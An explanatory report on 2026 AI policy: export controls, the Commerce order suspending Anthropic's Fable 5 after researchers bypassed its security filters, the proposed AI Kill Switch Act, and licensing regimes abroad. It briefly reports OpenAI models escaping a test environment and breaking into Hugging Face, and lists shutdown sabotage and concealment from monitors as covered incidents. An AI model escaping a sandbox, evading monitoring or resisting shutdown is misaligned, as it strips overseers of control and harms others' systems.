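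The United States has partly loosened its policy on direct chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chips, with customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Katten describes this as a narrow pathway for less powerful chips, with a presumption that BIS will refuse other direct sales.

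Renting abroad let Chinese developers use Nvidia's best hardware despite American and Chinese restrictions on buying it. If the new rule works, some of them will switch to Chinese chips, which will give Chinese manufacturers more revenue and more experience with demanding customers. American critics of export controls consider this a serious drawback. But the Chinese government was already steering buyers towards domestic chips before the United States restricted renting, so the rule would speed up an existing shift. How many developers switch depends on whether Chinese factories can make enough good chips.

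## Can a government withdraw an AI model that is already in use?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law against two AI models that people were already using. Within hours nobody could use either model, and the public version stayed unavailable for about nineteen days. This was a more direct use of export law than the November 2026 rule on rented compute, which works through chips that have to be shipped.

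### The letter of June 12

The American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block many requests about computer security. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending software against attack.

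Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards on computer security. According to the podcast ChinaTalk, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned someone in the Trump administration on Thursday, June 11. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

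The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, quotes the letter's main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models that night.

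This was an "is informed" letter, the kind of notice the department had already used to stop particular chip sales. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it was the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But a "foreign person" in export law includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, even if that person lives in the US, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. An internet address or a bank card gives a company some idea of where a customer is, but it reveals little about whether a customer in Seattle is American or Canadian.

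The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It also said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Checking passports or residence permits on that scale would take far longer than 90 minutes, so the only safe way to exclude some users was to block everyone's access to Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

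Iran's mobile operators could use their subscriber databases to exempt chosen people, but Anthropic had no comparable record of its users' nationality. If Anthropic had kept such a record, Americans would probably not have lost access to Fable 5, but the government would also have found it easier to choose who could use the next model.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could have barred some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

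The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints. That is a fair objection to controlling software that people can copy, but it fits this case less well. The order was hard to apply to only some users, but applying it to everyone was very easy because only the developer served the model, which made its servers a chokepoint.

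### How serious was the bypass?

The government was concerned that an adversary could use the model for cyberattacks. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

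Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypass techniques, so the government's standard would halt every new release by every leading company.

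The company later said that in its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese users did not deny them this capability. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

These are mostly Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic wanted its product back. The government also has a better argument than the one Sacks made. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the filters keep Mythos-level abilities from the public, and a bypass that produces something harmless today might be a first step towards one that produces something dangerous. But Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours testing before the launch and found no technique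 that broadly defeated the safeguards. On the public evidence the risk was real, but shutting down the whole service looks out of proportion to such a weak demonstration of it.

Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no common way to measure a "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. A scale like this would have given Lutnick and Anthropic specific criteria to debate, though governments may not want to rely on one that the companies wrote.

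### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Everyone else still needed a licence, and so did every foreign user of Fable 5. The annex was in effect a whitelist, which Lutnick reserved the right to change at any time.

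The more dangerous version therefore came back first. This order makes sense because the department could check a short list of organisations that defend critical infrastructure but could not check the general public.

The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Lutnick's letter of June 30, as Spencer Fane summarises it, names three commitments by Anthropic:

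- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Anthropic goes further in its own list, promising designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, a significant amount of compute for government testing and research, and early access to its threat reports.

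Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also makes Fable 5 refuse more requests during ordinary coding and debugging and hand them to an older model. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the department had to take the model off the market.

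After June 30, the government's licence requirement no longer applied, but Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which further partners could have Mythos 5.

### The legal theory in four steps

The letter cited two legal provisions but explained neither at length. Four things had to be true for the letter to bind Anthropic in the way the company understood it to.

**A hosted model is an item that export law covers.** The export regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, note that the letter did not identify which other items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were needed for, and that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had covered weights, not models.

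Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on an exception for software already in wide circulation. The exception seems to fit published software better than Fable 5, which many people could use but nobody outside Anthropic could download.

The government's best reply relies on the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would apply to Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly anyone else. He also suggests that an answer that helps somebody build a cyber weapon could itself be controlled technology. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the models, not their answers.

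**Giving someone access is an export.** Most of the legal dispute is about this step. Sending an item abroad is plainly an export. For access inside the United States, the department relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, if an engineer in California gives a Chinese colleague there the plans for a controlled machine, the law treats this as an export to China.

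Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which the department said "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have long taken to mean that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives apparently agreed, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to fill the gap. Even the November rule on rented compute applies its licence requirement to chips that have left the country.

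Commerce could answer that people with access to a model can extract its technology piece by piece through distillation, in which a rival sends the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss the argument.

The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which machines run. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the chance of such reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

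Section 744.22 of the regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter applied this provision to the whole world. Read literally, it required a licence for every foreign person, including those with no connection to military intelligence.

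Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds is unprecedented. The department could argue that an intelligence officer could evade a control limited to a few countries by opening an account through a front company in Norway. That would justify checks on suspicious accounts more easily than a ban on all foreigners, particularly as the same officer could borrow an American's account, which the letter did not restrict.

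**Interim controls need no prior rule.** The letter also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In a June 18 letter, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had first gone through the interagency review and public notice that the next part of that section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

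Past practice gives Kessler some support, because "is informed" letters exist so that the bureau can act without the delay of making a rule. But the chip letters concerned objects that export law plainly covered. The bureau can use a letter to add a licence requirement to an item without the usual procedure, but a letter can't by itself make something an item under export law. This step therefore depends on the first one.

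Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls the order's backing novel and uncertain. Both, however, express doubt that using a model remotely is an export. If it isn't, the order could still keep foreign employees away from the weights, but the public service could have stayed online. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

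Anthropic could hardly rely on that on a Friday evening, when disobeying the letter risked criminal penalties. That risk made the letter effective whether or not its legal theory was sound.

Other statutes would not clearly have worked better. Sanctions law covers remote use more easily than export law does, since the Treasury already restricts some cloud services under its Russia sanctions. But according to the Harvard essay, sanctions law forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests a clearer option within export law, a temporary category in which the bureau could publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers could then tell in advance whether their next model would need a licence.

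### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to the model and that the order exceeded the export statute. It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and, according to The Next Web (2026), signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop enforcement in the meantime.

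Anthropic's models were available again a week later. Legion dropped the case, and no court ruled on the question it had raised. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The same thing could easily happen again. A shutdown of two or three weeks does real damage to a company like Legion, but it may end before a judge can rule on it. The department can then use the same theory in another letter, with no precedent for or against it.

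### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill to give the government an explicit shutdown power. One prompt was the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, for which the department "had to awkwardly use an export law," according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The other was an incident that month in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

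The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others through an API or hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

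The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order a company to use these abilities after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
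- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The second is narrow and applies only after people have died or lost a great deal of money. The fourth is extremely broad, because AI systems often do things nobody intended and the definition sets no minimum level of harm.

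A company could owe fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. If Anthropic had defied such an order for the nineteen days that Fable 5 was off, it would have faced at most $380 million in fines, about 0.04% of its latest valuation of more than $900 billion. The fine alone might not deter a company of that size, but the government could also ask a court to enforce the law.

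The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. Under that timetable, Anthropic would have had a decision about the June 12 order by June 19, eleven days before the department lifted its controls. A company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue.

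#### Objections to the bill

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a compulsory off switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit, as researchers did with the Clipper Chip's built-in government access. It warns that banks and power grids will come to depend on AI systems that somebody can turn off remotely, and that foreign governments will distrust those systems.

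The comparison with the Clipper Chip seems weak for hosted models. No law required Anthropic to have an off switch, but it shut off Fable 5 in an evening because whoever runs the servers can always stop serving a model. The bill would leave the switch with the company and wouldn't give the government a key. The worry about dependence is more serious. The bill partly accounts for it by requiring CISA to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, along with fallback to a backup or an earlier version.

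The article also objects that revenue and computing cost are poor proxies for danger, and that CISA would have too much discretion. Its strongest objection is to the exemption for testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so the bill might not cover one of the incidents that prompted it. A government lawyer could reply that a model is no longer in a test once it breaks into somebody else's computers, but the bill would be better if it stated this explicitly.

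It probably wouldn't cover the Fable 5 case either, although Lieu's office says it addresses both. The Amazon researchers got the model to do what they asked. Nobody died, and the model hid nothing and pursued no goal of its own. Supporters say it would allow action on a credible risk of catastrophe, but the emergency section requires an incident that has already happened. Credible risk appears only in the part on the abilities companies must maintain.

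Nor could the bill do much about a model whose weights are already public.

The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives lists the "AI Kill Switch" bill as introduced. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### One letter or a standing power

| | Letter to Anthropic | AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced |
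| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground for acting | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A covered incident that has occurred |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two others |
| Who is exposed | Any company the department writes to | Large providers of hosted AI |
| Limit on the measure | None in the letter | Proportionate to the incident |
| Explanation | None in the letter | A report to Congress |
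| Way to object | Negotiation or a lawsuit | Petition within 48 hours, then an appeals court |
| Penalties | Civil and criminal | Civil, up to $20 million a day |

A letter's main advantage is that it lets officials act quickly against a danger no legislator foresaw. If they learn that a public model can help attack hospitals, they shouldn't have to wait for an attack before acting, as they might under the bill. Officials can also change a letter quickly, as Lutnick did when he restored the first organisations' access after two weeks.

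Because the government published no standard, nobody else can tell what the rule is. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. These facts don't prove that the letter was a punishment, but without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor the government could show whether it was. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic would obviously benefit from such safeguards, as would its customers.

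The standing power looks better for that reason, if Congress can write a trigger that covers a serious and well-tested risk before anyone gets hurt. The bill's current text doesn't do this. It also leaves the export statutes unchanged, so an official who wanted to avoid the bill's conditions could still withdraw a model by sending a letter under those statutes.

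## Who may open an AI model service to the public?

Anthropic did not need permission to release Fable 5 in June 2026, so when the US government objected, the company had to withdraw a model already in use. In China, a company must register a chatbot with the state before offering it to the public. Italy's privacy regulator has acted against two chatbots after they launched, and the European Union can now take models off its market. The US government has begun asking companies to hold back releases.

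| | When the state acts | Who decides | What it examines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Before launch | The internet regulator | The model's answers and training data |
| Italy | After launch | The data-protection authority | The handling of personal data |
| European Union | Usually after launch | The European Commission | Compliance with the AI Act and large-scale risks |
| United States | Before launch, if the company agrees | White House offices and security agencies | Mainly hacking ability |

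### Registration in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China, but not models that a company or university uses only internally. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains that a provider must register if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation. This seems to include almost any chatbot that people can ask about the news.

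A company that offers its own model must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose provincial office reviews the filing before the national office does. An app that just calls someone else's filed model, for example through an API, needs only a local registration.

The provider has to submit a security assessment with its filing. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of other people's rights. It sets these pass marks:

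- At least 90% of the answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of 500 or more forbidden questions.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of another set of 500 or more questions that it ought to answer.

With 500 questions in each of the last two sets, the model must refuse at least 475 of the forbidden ones and at most 25 of the permitted ones. The permitted set must include questions about China's political system and history. The model therefore has to answer political questions in ways that officials accept, and a developer can't pass by training it to avoid politics altogether.

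By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 apps had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). About 60% of those filings came in 2025. The CAC added 48 services and 46 apps in January and February 2026 and another 72 services and 49 apps in March and April, bringing the totals to 868 services and 530 apps. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) puts the capital's share of the filed models at 30%.

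Judging by those numbers, Chinese companies can usually pass, but the lists include only the services that succeeded. They don't record how many companies gave up or how much the others changed their models to pass.

Foreign models face barriers from both the Chinese state and their own developers. Article 20 of the measures lets the CAC arrange "technical measures" against a service from abroad that breaks Chinese rules, which in practice means network blocking. A Chinese start-up can't easily get around this by building an app on ChatGPT, because the technical document requires anyone who uses another company's foundation model to choose one that has completed the filing. In the summer of 2023, Apple also removed many ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store because they lacked the necessary permits. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves choose not to offer their services in China.

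### Italy's two blocks

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, can in effect ban a chatbot from serving Italians, though it has no power to license AI models. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58 of the GDPR lets it limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, and a chatbot has to process whatever its users type.

The Garante used this power against OpenAI on March 30, 2023. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, informed users poorly and did not check their ages, and that the model gave inaccurate answers about people. A data leak ten days earlier had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover if it disobeyed the order.

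OpenAI carried out the block itself by refusing connections from Italian internet addresses. This was much easier than the task Anthropic faced with Fable 5, because the Garante's order applied to people in Italy regardless of their nationality.

ChatGPT returned on April 28 after the Garante gave OpenAI a list of conditions. OpenAI published more information about how it used data, let people object to training on their data and asked Italian users to confirm their age, but the model changed very little. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the original violations and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

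The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went differently. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

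By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which stopped new downloads. At first, people could still use the service through the website or an app they had already installed. The app stores mattered more than they had with OpenAI, which wanted to stay in Europe and would block its own users, because DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it. The order had no expiry date, so it stands until the Garante or a court lifts it.

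The order against DeepSeek also applied only to the company's own service. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so an Italian firm can run the model on its own servers without sending any data to China.

Each national authority could act alone in these cases because neither developer had a base in the EU at the time. OpenAI established one in Ireland in February 2024, and the Irish regulator has since taken the lead in supervising it under the GDPR. A national authority can still take urgent temporary measures, but the Garante could not easily repeat its 2023 action against OpenAI.

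### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act lets a company launch a general-purpose model without waiting for approval. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission and assess the risks, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, according to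 The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could owe €600 million.

In principle, the Commission uses these powers in stages. It normally asks for documents before it evaluates a model, and it can order risk-reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk. It may also offer the company a structured dialogue before it orders anything. This process would probably be too slow for the kind of problem that led Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act against Anthropic within a day or so, but it would give the company a chance to dispute the evidence.

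The European Commission has so far described milder work than its new powers allow. Companies had to follow the rules for a year before enforcement began, and the Commission reports that during that year its AI Office received information from the leading developers and held technical talks with them about compliance. Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* adds that the office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers inside AI companies and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

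Staffing may limit how often the Commission can use the stronger powers. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Evaluating a frontier model requires scarce experts, and the companies have far more of them than the AI Office does.

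A recall would work much better against a hosted model than against published weights, because the provider could close the hosted model to European users, as OpenAI did in Italy.

### The American order of June 2

President Trump signed an order on frontier models ten days before the letter to Anthropic. He had cancelled a signing event on May 21 because he disliked an earlier version. PBS quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

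The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary framework. It works like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and defence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
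3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, although Fortune (2026) describes them as coming before a broader release. If the partners then had exclusive access to the model for two weeks, the public could wait 44 days after the government first got access.

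Section 3(c) rules out using these provisions to require a licence or any other advance permission. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalised the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not publish the document, the metrics or the date companies would start using it. Unlike Chinese developers, who can look up how many questions their chatbots must refuse, American developers may not know what score would make a model "covered".

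### GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

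OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. It planned to add more the following week and to release the model broadly within weeks.

Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI's announcement states only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". But The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman was explaining to his own employees why they couldn't release the product.

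OpenAI went along with the process but also objected to it, arguing that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The government's case is also about defence. If a model is unusually good at finding security flaws, a few weeks' delay gives hospitals and banks time to fix theirs before criminals can use it. That is a good reason for a short delay only if the early partners include the organisations that need the time, and a list of about 20 companies must leave most of them out.

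A limited release doesn't prove that the government forced the company to limit it. The Information notes that Anthropic had shared its Mythos model with only selected partners in April. Altman told staff that the limited preview was the best way to get GPT-5.6 to everyone as soon as possible.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards. The companies also promised to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as evidence that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord does not give the government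 a say over whether a particular model may launch.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate the government's dealings with the AI industry. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group adopted its charter in mid-October. Stan (2026) adds in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

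The administration has since relied on existing law and on deadlines that the companies accept. On November 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and one of the force's leaders, promised a list of the laws that already apply to AI companies "in the next week or two". The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quotes him warning that otherwise "535 legislators" could write a rule that kills the industry. The next day the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

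On December 3, officials and the six companies set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Because the companies hire their own auditors, the contracts will limit how independent the audits can be.

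### When a request works like a licence

A state that requires a licence makes companies wait for its consent and punishes those that go ahead without it. OpenAI waited, and the government approved the company's customers. It is harder to say what would have happened if the government had refused.

OpenAI had reason to expect trouble when the White House made its request. By then, Fable 5 had been offline for nearly two weeks, and an official had said that Anthropic refused to pause its release before the export letter arrived. In an interview relayed by Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026), Michael later said that the government could use export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate. He claimed that Anthropic came under those controls two hours after refusing to withdraw a model. Nobody has independently confirmed that timing, and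 there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI with the same treatment.

The order's promise not to create a licence offers less protection than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5(a) leaves every agency's other legal powers intact. Officials can make a voluntary request under the framework and, if the company refuses, send it a letter under export law, as long as courts have not rejected the legal theory behind that letter. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor has reason to agree to a request even if officials never threaten it.

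For these reasons, the GPT-5.6 request seems to have worked much like a temporary licence. It lacked published criteria, a deadline for the decision and written reasons, which help make a real licence tolerable. It also had an advantage for OpenAI, which objected in public without breaking the law and could legally have launched anyway. Such a request will put less pressure on a company if the government has no plausible national-security reason to restrict its model.

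China's "filing" requirement has a similarly misleading name. A chatbot provider must wait for the CAC to finish processing its filing before opening the service to the public, whereas a company that only has to give notice can normally go ahead without waiting.

### Appeals

A developer in the EU has the clearest route to challenge a regulator's decision. It can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, and the court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In Italy, a company can challenge the Garante in the ordinary courts, as OpenAI did over its fine. Neither route is quick. ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks because OpenAI negotiated with the Garante, without a court ruling.

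Chinese law generally allows companies to request an official review of an agency's decision or to sue. But a developer needs a decision to contest, and it may never get one if officials keep sending its application back for more work. A company that will soon need the same regulator to accept its next model also has little incentive to sue.

A voluntary request from the American government leaves the least to appeal against. The June order explicitly creates no rights enforceable in court, and there was no order restricting GPT-5.6 for a judge to review. OpenAI could have argued that officials had coerced it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of legal action to make private companies suppress speech on the government's behalf. But OpenAI would have had to show that officials had threatened it and that releasing a model counts as speech. A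 business left off the list of 20 would have had an even weaker case than Anthropic's customer Legion, which at least had a letter from the Commerce Secretary to show the court.

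## How does a government secure AI compute and models for its own use?

Governments are also customers for AI. The government whose agencies asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 wants such models for its own analysts and scientists, and it has to compete for chips with companies that can often pay more. If a government can't buy what it needs, it can build its own machines, bargain for access, or use the law to put itself ahead of other customers.

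| Route, from mildest to most coercive | What the government gets | Recent example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying a service | Access on agreed terms | The Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts |
| Reserving capacity | Chips set aside for a fixed period | India's pool of GPUs from private providers |
| Building public machines | Computers whose users it selects | Europe's AI factories |
| Making access a condition | Compute or early access in return for money, a permit or relief from a restriction | Possibly Anthropic's promises of June 2026 |
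| Priority order | A place ahead of other customers | Routine in defence, but no publicly known order for AI chips or a model |
| Seizure | The chips, the building or the weights | None publicly known |

### Buying and reserving

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI, according to its notice for that contract.

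By late February, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. A national security memorandum issued in June calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

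Scarcity reduces what these budgets can buy. The one-year rental price of an H100 rose 60% in the year to October 2026, so the same money now buys 62.5% as many hours (1 ÷ 1.6). If the price is now $2.50 an hour (an assumption, since contracts vary), $200 million rents about 9,100 chips for a year, compared with about 14,600 at the earlier price.

Private developers reserve capacity on a much larger scale. Hindustan Times reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts from Elon Musk's SpaceX, in a deal worth up to $45 billion. That is 225 times the ceiling of one of the Pentagon contracts.

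American agencies also find it harder than private companies do to sign long contracts, because Congress funds most agencies a year at a time. A company can sign for a new cluster as soon as its board agrees, but the stopgap budget that runs to December 11, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), generally bars the Pentagon from starting projects that had no funding the year before.

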